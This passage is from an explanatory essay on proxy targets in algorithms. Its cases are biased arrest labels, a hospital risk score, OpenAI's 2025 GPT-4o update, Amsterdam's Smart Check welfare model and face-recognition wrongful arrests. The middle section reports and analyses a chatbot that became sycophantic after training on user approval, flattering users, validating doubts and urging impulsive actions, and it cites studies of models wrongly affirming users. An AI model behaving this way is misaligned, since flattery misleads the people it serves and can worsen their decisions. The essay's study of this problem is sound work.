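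As a small example, let *Y* be how much a person offends compared with the average, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let *Z* be +1 for people in heavily policed neighbourhoods and −1 for people in lightly policed ones, with equal chances. Offending is independent of neighbourhood, but arrests depend on it, so the arrest record is *Y* + 0.5*Z*. For simplicity, there are no other features.

| Model | Prediction | Squared error on arrests | Squared error on offending |
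|---|---|---|---|
| Without *Z* | 0 for everyone | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| With *Z* | +0.5 or −0.5, by neighbourhood | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Without *Z*, the best prediction for everyone is the average, 0. Its squared error on offending is 1, the variance of *Y*. Its squared error on arrests is 1.25, because 0.5*Z* adds a variance of 0.25. With *Z*, the best prediction of arrests is 0.5*Z*, which lowers the error on arrests to 1. But it raises the error on offending to 1.25, because the predictions are now on average half a unit too high in heavily policed areas and half a unit too low elsewhere. The formula gives the same increase in the error on offending: 1.25 − 1.00 − 2 × 0 = 0.25.

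A million more arrest records would only make the estimate of the 0.5 more precise. A developer could not tell from those records that the 0.5 comes from policing. Suppose instead that people in heavily policed areas did offend more, by exactly this amount, and that arrests recorded offending perfectly. The records of arrests and neighbourhoods would look identical to those in the first example, but using *Z* would reduce the error on offending from 1.25 to 1.00. To decide whether to include *Z*, the developer needs information about policing that is not in the dataset.

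### When more information does help

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that more information does generally help if the proxy differs from the truth only by random error that is independent of everything else. For example, clerks who occasionally mistype an arrest record at random don't create the problem. This result agrees with Suresh and Guttag's point that random mistakes average out.

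A feature can also help despite label bias if it is closely enough related to the true outcome. Suppose that neighbourhood does affect offending in the example, so that *Y* is *bZ* plus unrelated causes, still with a variance of 1. The arrest record still adds 0.5*Z* to *Y*. The error on offending is 1 without *Z* and 1 − *b*² + 0.25 with it, so for positive *b*, using *Z* helps only when *b* is above 0.5. The error falls to 0.61 if *b* is 0.8 but rises to 1.21 if *b* is 0.2.

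The three researchers also derive a simpler rule for a single extra feature that enters the model linearly. Developers should leave the feature out if, among people who are otherwise alike, its correlation with the true outcome is zero or has the opposite sign to its correlation with the proxy. This rule does not catch every bad feature. When *b* is 0.2, neighbourhood is positively correlated with both arrests and offending, but using it still makes predictions of offending worse.

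When a model already includes past arrests, another feature can easily have opposite correlations with being arrested again and offending again. For example, two people may have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other in a lightly policed one. If the police catch a larger share of offences in the first neighbourhood, the person who lives there has probably committed fewer offences. That person is more likely to be arrested again but less likely to offend again.

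### Arrests and hospital bills

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future arrests, using 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model used age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody has a record of all the crimes these people later committed, so the researchers simulated future offending under a range of assumptions about how it relates to the area of arrest.

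The model that didn't use area was better at identifying future offenders when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while the model that used area was better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The experiment can't show which assumption is true because the offences were simulated, but a developer can use it to see how much the choice of features depends on an assumption that arrest data cannot test.

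Health records allow a more direct test because they contain both spending and illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the data that Obermeyer's team had released. These data are synthetic, to protect patients' privacy, but imitate the statistics of the real records. They trained two models to predict future spending, one on 150 features, including past spending and demographic details, and the other on only the 128 of those that described current health. For each model, they counted how many of the patients it would enrol had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

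The smaller model, which left out past spending, found more high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients than the larger one, however many places the programme had. Past spending predicts future spending well, but it partly reflects who gets care, so removing it made the model rely more on illness.

The two researchers' teams faced the same flawed label, and deleting 22 columns reduced the harm even though the target was still spending. This is a partial exception to the idea that a data fix cannot help with a bad target. But a developer would delete those columns only after deciding that spending was a poor measure of need. The smaller model would generally look like a mistake if it were judged by how well it predicts spending.

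Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that developers who can't get the true outcome for everyone collect it for a smaller group. A few thousand careful health assessments might be too few to train a model on but enough to show which features make its predictions of need worse.

### A chatbot rewarded for approval

Language models can have the same problem, because part of their training pushes them towards a reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. OpenAI first trains a model on a broad set of ideal answers, then has it write several responses to a prompt. Reward signals rate the responses for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The combined reward is the target, so adding or reweighting a signal changes what OpenAI is training the model to do.

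In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The updated model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

A thumbs-up records that somebody liked an answer at the time. This is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, just as high spending usually means a patient is ill. But people also tend to like answers that agree with them. In terms of the earlier example, the quality of the answer is *Y*, agreement with the user is *Z*, and approval reflects both.

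Training a chatbot on a proxy such as user approval can do more damage than using a proxy to rank patients. The hospital software could only sort people whose spending was already determined by other things. A language model writes the answers that users rate, so training can increase approval by making those answers more agreeable without improving them.

OpenAI believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company did not publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and user approval has 10%, the frank answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the primary signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer wins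 by 0.72 to 0.68, even though each answer's scores on the two signals are unchanged.

The evidence that the reward caused the problem is weaker here than in the hospital case. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also included fresher data and changes to how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, gave the simpler explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

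### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the new model seemed to like it.

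Those A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, side-by-side preferences, and how much people used the product. OpenAI was therefore using approval to check a model trained partly on approval, and testing a system against its own proxy can't reveal that the proxy is wrong. The Society of Actuaries had done something similar in health care when it compared the ten most widely used risk algorithms, including the one Obermeyer's team studied, by how accurately they predicted costs.

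Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The investigation reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, and that the company overruled the team after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

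The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Removing the thumbs signal from training might not remove the pressure towards approval. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, a forum post about the episode, points out that a company which releases only the updates that do well in A/B tests is also optimising for whatever those tests measure. The company keeps large changes that raise user retention, much as training keeps small changes that raise a reward. The comparison alone doesn't show how strong this effect is, which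 depends on how many updates a company tries and how often A/B results decide whether it releases them.

### Did sycophancy go away?

Experts in Fortune (2025) predicted that targeted changes might bring small improvements, but that fully addressing sycophancy would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a new reward signal in training its next major model. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model. In early measurements on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

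Changing the target helped a great deal, but the sycophancy score is another proxy, and it can only discourage the kinds of flattery that the scoring method detects.

Much flattery is hard to recognise because there is no correct answer to compare it with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts about personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged each writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that across their datasets the models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did.

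In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic one ended up about one point more convinced that they were right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training on these ratings would therefore reward worse advice, at least if repairing the relationship was the better outcome.

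More recent tests suggest that the problem persists. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, with different system prompts. With no special instructions, it agreed with the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. In another test, where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, its accuracy was 59.6%, but this rose to 81.9% when the researchers instructed it to put accuracy before agreement. These figures can't be compared directly with those for GPT-5, because the tests and models differ, but they show that a lot of sycophancy remained by default.

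Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the model, while another 198 got feedback on their emails from one of the versions. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the default, but they did not rate the two deliberately sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default. Ratings like these would discourage a company from making its model franker but give it little reason to add more flattery.

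This fits with Cheng and colleagues' results. They had adjusted their sycophantic chatbot to be about as agreeable as commercial models, so both studies found that people preferred the usual amount of agreement to less of it. However, Naveed and Fain's participants did not suffer obvious harm. The finished emails were about equally good with every version, and about the same number of people changed their opinions.

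### Is a new label just better data?

Obermeyer and colleagues describe their repair as a change to the data, specifically its labels, and write that "we must change the data we feed the algorithm". Someone could therefore reasonably object that the hospital case is a success for better data.

The objection is partly right. The manufacturer changed a column in its training set, kept the same learning method, and needed no special statistical techniques for making models fairer. Making new labels also takes a lot of data work, since someone who understands the subject has to find and extract the relevant records and test the result.

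But calling the repair a data fix obscures the decision that mattered, which was to change the target. An engineer told to improve the hospital data would probably have collected records from more Black patients, filled in missing claims and corrected billing errors. These changes could have made the spending predictions more accurate, but they wouldn't have closed the gap in care, because Black patients really did cost less than equally ill White patients.

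Choosing a new label also required a judgement about what the programme was for. Spending was a reasonable label if the programme was meant to save money, which was one of its aims. Evidence suggests that such programmes mainly prevent sudden declines in health, which is a reason to predict avoidable costs instead. A hospital that wants to help the sickest people might prefer to predict the number of chronic conditions. All three labels are defensible and their predictions are highly correlated, but the share of Black patients selected ranges from 14.1% to 26.7%. A hospital could not choose between these aims by collecting more insurance claims. The manufacturer tried an index that combined health and cost, which was a compromise between aims.

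Nobody can look up a patient's true need, so the new label was not simply a corrected record of it either. Obermeyer and colleagues note that there is no single precise way to measure health. Correcting a label is harder to distinguish from choosing a new one when the label records an official's opinion, as it can in welfare checks. Adebamowo and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask whether a study measures the right thing before they ask how well it measures it, because carefully documented data cannot make up for a badly chosen target.

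OpenAI could similarly have collected thumbs-up ratings from ten times as many users, with every country and age group represented, and it would have had a more precise measure of what people like. But to reward the model for being less sycophantic, the company had to decide that an answer people like can still be a bad one. Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the April reward did not give that principle enough weight.

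## What happened when Amsterdam corrected the data for its welfare algorithm?

Amsterdam built Smart Check, a program that picked out welfare applications for investigation, and an early version was biased against migrants. The city reweighted the training data but kept the same target, whereas the manufacturer of the hospital software had improved its product by changing the target. Amsterdam then tried the new version on real applicants. Outsiders can rarely follow such a project from start to finish, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is still little evidence on how public-sector systems behave in use.

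### What the city wanted

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications for irregularities and can pass them to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

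The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than its caseworkers. One document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. Officials knew about the national childcare benefits scandal, in which the government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and they meant to do better.

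Amsterdam designed its welfare algorithm, Smart Check, with a lot of care. The city consulted academics, its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates its score mostly by adding up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised or lowered the score. Smart Check used 15 features, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to leave out features such as postcodes that might reveal ethnicity indirectly. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

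### Learning from past investigations

The training data were about 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the case had been worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two weaknesses in these data.

The labels were one possible source of bias. An investigator can check whether an applicant has an undeclared savings account, but it is partly a matter of opinion whether a mistake is serious enough to justify an investigation. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If staff judged migrants' mistakes more harshly, the labels would contain that bias.

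The other was the sample, in which more than half of the cases carried the label "worthy of investigation", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model had learned from cases that somebody had already found suspicious, but it was going to screen everyone.

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

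The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the other direction, and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### How the reweighting worked

The city corrected only for nationality. Among cases labelled worthy of investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. Among the remaining cases, it did the opposite.

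Suppose, for example, that the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and that 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western applicants have the label "worthy". A common formula sets the weights so that each group has the overall rate of 50%.

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
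| Non-Western, worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label. If having several past addresses predicted the label only because migrants tend to have more of them, the model would no longer gain anything by using that information. The developers need everyone's nationality to calculate the weights, even though the model never uses it.

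Reweighting leaves each individual label unchanged. The weights roughly cancel out the original difference on average if it came from prejudiced labelling, but by design they make the data less accurate if it came from real differences in how often the two groups made mistakes. Amsterdam could not tell from its records which was the case, for the same reason that arrest records alone can't show how much of an arrest rate is due to policing.

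The correction worked by the city's own measure. The model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and of Dutch and non-Dutch ones. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

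Reweighting by nationality also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, who had already been less likely to be wrongly flagged. The city had not checked for this side effect. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials in a letter that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, published by the Dutch statistics office (CBS), describes an earlier study at the city, in which a researcher compared several fairness methods in 2020 and concluded that they don't always work as promised and that much depends on the quality of the original dataset.

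### The pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications over a few months. This time an investigation could have consequences for the applicant.

The bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people for investigation than before, although the main purpose had been to send fewer. The chance that a flagged application deserved investigation hardly changed.

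Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

These results are somewhat uncertain. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures. The differences did not change the overall findings, and the journalists saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers.

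### Four answers to whether the model was fair

The published figures for the original model, before reweighting, show why the city's choice of measure mattered so much.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of everyone in the group whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of everyone in the group whom it wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate: among people who should not be flagged, the share who were | 25.86% | 43.88% |
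| Among people it flagged, the share it flagged wrongly | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch people worse by the first three measures but Dutch people worse by the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistakes.

The figures also imply what share of each group had the label "worthy of investigation". Wrongly flagged Dutch people made up 13.70% of the whole Dutch group and 25.86% of the Dutch people who should not have been flagged. People who should not have been flagged were therefore 13.70 / 25.86, or 53%, of the group, and the other 47% had the label. For non-Dutch people, 17.68 / 43.88 gives 40% without the label, so about 60% had it. These shares are close to the share in the training data and far above 7%, so the figures probably describe cases that were already under suspicion.

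This difference in base rates, the shares of each group with the label, makes the measures conflict. Let *p* be a group's base rate and let *m* be the share of its labelled cases that the model misses. Let precision, written *v*, be the share of flagged people whom the model flagged rightly. In a group of *N* people, the model then rightly flags *Np*(1 − *m*). By the definition of precision, there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrongly flagged people for each rightly flagged one, so it wrongly flags

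*Np*(1 − *m*)(1 − *v*)/*v*.

Dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who should not be flagged gives

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to prove that if two groups have different base rates, a tool with equal precision for both cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates, except in trivial or unattainable cases such as a tool that never makes a mistake. If Smart Check had found half of the labelled cases in each group and been right about two thirds of the people it flagged in each, its false positive rate would still have been 22% for Dutch people and 37% for non-Dutch people.

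Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both were right, and at least one of the two measures had to differ between the groups because, in the Florida data they argued over, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were recorded as reoffending.

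Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a parallel result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If a given score means the same risk in both groups, then the groups generally cannot have equal average scores both among people who reoffend and among people who don't.

Even if Amsterdam had equalized its measure across the two groups, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would still have faced a higher risk of investigation than their Dutch counterparts. If the city had lowered the wrongly flagged share of non-Dutch people to the Dutch level of 13.70%, their false positive rate would have been 34% (13.70 / 40.3), compared with 26% for Dutch people. After the reweighting, the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially.

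### How serious is the conflict?

The theorems rule out equality on all of these measures at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off when it compares it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing one bias always increases another.

Small differences between groups may also be acceptable, and *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) argues that a developer who tolerates them can nearly satisfy several fairness measures at once. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) calculates how large the differences must be. If two groups have the same average score, for example, the scores must misstate the groups' true rates by amounts that differ by at least the gap between those rates. In the Amsterdam figures that gap is about 13 percentage points, which is not small.

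The gap in false positive rates might be much smaller among ordinary applicants. Suppose that 6% of one group and 8% of another deserved investigation, and that in each group a model found half of them and was right about half the people it flagged. The false positive rates would be 3.2% and 4.3%. Many people could accept that difference, though someone in the second group would still be about a third more likely to be investigated needlessly. Part of the conflict in Amsterdam may therefore have come from training and testing on suspicious cases.

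### What better data might have fixed

The excess of investigations is the easiest failure to explain. A model trained on data in which half the cases deserve investigation will give scores that are far too high for a population in which few do. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27. If 7% of ordinary applications deserve investigation and they otherwise resemble the training cases, those odds must be multiplied by 7/93, which gives 0.096, or a chance of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The true chance could be even lower than 9%, since 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged and many of those people had done nothing wrong.

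Training on a representative sample of applicants would have fixed this. Raising the threshold, which is part of how the algorithm is used, would also have fixed it, without new training data.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and nobody has established its cause. The city had set its weights to cancel a pattern in past investigations, so they would overcorrect if that pattern was weaker among new applicants, as it could well have been. If caseworkers had needed stronger grounds to investigate non-Dutch people, those investigations would have been justified more often, even if non-Dutch applicants in general made no more mistakes than anyone else. The finding that caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch people more often fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

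Chance may have contributed too. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the number for women would be about 22% higher. A gap at least that large would appear roughly one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. If it had wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women instead, the same 22% gap would be very hard to attribute to chance.

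A longer pilot would have reduced this uncertainty, so de Koning's request for another year was reasonable on statistical grounds. Random checks would have helped even more, because they show how often ordinary applicants make mistakes, regardless of whom caseworkers suspect. In a 2024 letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink announced a trial that adds random checks to those based on suspicion, to find out whether bias influences enforcement. But if 7% of applications deserve investigation, finding 200 such cases at random means investigating almost 2,900 people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong, even though the project was meant to bother fewer people.

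No sample, however large, could have settled which fairness measure the city should use, because people who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about how to weigh efficiency against harm. The city could have equalised the share of flags that were wrong, so that a flag was equally reliable for every group, but it decided that this measure put too much weight on efficiency and too little on the harm to vulnerable groups.

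### Whether to screen applicants at all

The people whom Smart Check would screen objected to the experiment itself. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its criticism led the city to use fewer features and to drop age. After six months the council stopped cooperating, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". The city went ahead with the experiment. Open Research Amsterdam, a website about the city's research, credits the council with "valuable input".

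The council also argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. The low fraud rate partly supports this argument. Among 1,000 applications with 30 frauds, a model that caught 60% of the frauds and wrongly flagged only 10% of the other applications would flag 18 people correctly and 97 wrongly. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud, so its results may not have been that poor. But a better model would still not have addressed the complaint about rights.

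De Koning doubted that the council would ever have approved, and thought emotion about the benefits system played too large a part. Others involved drew different lessons, according to the Pulitzer Center account. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said Amsterdam would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again, and that starting with one of the most complicated systems had perhaps been a mistake. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, complained that councillors heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. She thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified.

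Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was uneasy about the decision to stop because it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold an algorithm to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Their concern is reasonable, and it applies beyond Amsterdam. In October 2026, Gore-Langton reported in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* that an internal analysis at the UWV, the Dutch national benefits agency, had found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly.

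Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that caseworkers discriminate and said the council had always said so. She didn't think this bias justified using an algorithm, and she wanted the city to deal with benefits that lag behind the cost of living and with officials' distrust of claimants. Amnesty International similarly called in June 2026 for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and for agencies to stop using them in the meantime, according to van Trigt's article *Amnesty International* (2026).

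De Zwart thought the city had used every tool of responsible AI on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. That system would make mistakes too, but a person it wrongly flagged might get an unnecessary letter about benefits instead of a visit from an investigator.

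## What if the harm comes from how people use the output?

A wrong answer from software can waste a few minutes of someone's time or put them in jail for several months, depending on what people do with it. For example, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, has represented several people whom police arrested after a false face recognition match. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reports 15 known cases in the United States, more than the nine in the Federation of American Scientists' count from March.

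In a search, software turns the face in a photograph into a template, a mathematical description of its features. It compares this template with those of every face in a database and gives each comparison a similarity score. Some systems show only the faces that score above a threshold, while others show a fixed number of the highest-scoring faces, however low their scores.

### Robert Williams in Detroit

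In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Security cameras filmed him from above, in poor light, with a baseball cap shading his face. Detroit police sent three stills to the Michigan State Police, who searched about 49 million photographs, including driving licence photos and mugshots.

*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023) reconstructs the search for Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb who later sued the city. Two matching programs each returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photo of Williams came ninth on one list, but his newer licence photo wasn't on it. The other list had no photos of him. An FBI search for the same face returned no candidates.

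An analyst picked Williams from the 486 results. She had rated the still "poor", and eight of the 13 facial features on her form were wholly or partly hidden. A supervisor, who received only the still and Williams's photo, approved her choice four minutes later. The report they sent to Detroit included a warning in capital letters that it was only a lead and did not give police probable cause, the legal grounds for an arrest.

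A detective then put Williams's photo in a six-photo lineup and showed it to a security contractor. She had seen the thief only in the same video, but she picked Williams. The detective wrote in the warrant request that face recognition had come back "with a hit".

Williams's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) also alleges that a salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but that the detective tried and failed to arrange a lineup with store staff. It alleges that the contractor already knew about the face match when she looked at the photos, and that nobody checked where Williams was during the theft, when he was driving home from work.

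Police arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Four days after the arrest, the detective concluded that Williams was not the man in the video. Detroit settled the lawsuit in 2024 without admitting liability. The settlement was $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

### Robert Dillon in Florida

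In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, a crabber in Fort Myers, Florida, for allegedly trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. The prosecutor dropped the charges, and Dillon sued in June 2026. This account comes from his *First Amended Complaint* (2026), and no court has ruled on it.

Dillon alleges that the search used an officer's phone photos of a computer screen showing the surveillance video. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features." The sergeant allegedly did not tell the investigating officer how many other people the search had returned or how they had scored.

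The officer telephoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. A colleague then showed a photo lineup to the restaurant's manager, but nobody showed any photos to the girl. The manager, who had seen the man that night but had not followed what he said to the girl, picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure.

The manager had also told the officer that the man was a regular customer. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county in the three days around the incident. The officer allegedly left both facts out of the warrant application, along with the phone call. The plate search proves little alone, since Dillon could have travelled another way, but he lives five hours away and so is unlikely to be a regular customer.

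The city and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office declined to comment on the lawsuit, according to Common Dreams. The Jacksonville sheriff had earlier said of anyone who offered a face match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office" (Waagmeester, 2026, *Law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*). The ACLU attributed the search to a statewide system run by the Pinellas County sheriff, but Dillon's amended complaint no longer lists that sheriff's office as a defendant.

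### A casino in Reno

In September 2023, face recognition software at the Peppermill casino in Reno flagged Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Futurism reports that the software labeled him a "100 percent match". Casino security stopped him, and a police officer arrested him for trespassing.

Killinger says that he tried to show the officer several identity documents, a pay stub and his vehicle registration, and that the officer accused him of getting a fake licence through a friend at the licensing office (Our Town Reno, *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*). This Is Reno (2026) reports that the officer later testified to having had no training in face recognition.

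The casino settled with Killinger. A judge has ruled that the officer is immune from liability for the arrest but the city is not. Other claims against the officer continue, including one that he fabricated evidence. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Killinger's lawyers also allege that poor training has led to thousands of unlawful arrests in Reno, a number no court has confirmed.

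### How many innocent people a search returns

Better training data could make false matches rarer. How much this would help depends on the size of the database and how police set up the search.

Suppose a database holds *N* faces and the software wrongly reports a match in a fraction *f* of comparisons between different people. If the culprit is not in the database, a search returns *Nf* false matches on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or roughly 1 − e^(−*Nf*). With 10 million faces and one false match per million comparisons, a search returns 10 innocent people on average. A model with one-tenth of that false match rate would still return one on average.

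| False matches per comparison | Average number of false matches | Chance of at least one | Share of all matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | over 99.9% | 5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% | 33% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 10% | 83% |

The middle columns assume that the culprit is not in the database. The last column assumes that the culprit is in the database in half of all searches and that the software then always finds him. At the first error rate, 100 searches would produce 50 correct matches and about 1,000 false ones. According to Williams's complaint, Detroit's former police chief, James Craig, gave a similar estimate, saying that the technology used by itself would misidentify someone 96% of the time.

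Accuracy matters, since a hundredfold improvement turns a match that is nearly always wrong into one that is usually right. But a model can only achieve its tested error rate on photographs like those in the test. King estimates that the thief's eyes were 17 to 20 pixels apart in the Detroit still. Software companies had told him that some products work reliably down to about 35 pixels if the picture is otherwise good, and that false matches become much more likely below that.

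Michigan's system also seems to have had no effective threshold. Each program returned either 243 candidates or none. If the culprit is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, and a better model would only fill it with people who look more like the culprit.

### Why a 93% match is not a 93% chance of guilt

A similarity score measures how alike two templates are, on a scale that differs between products. The chance that two photos show the same person also depends on how many other people would score as high, and on what police knew before they searched.

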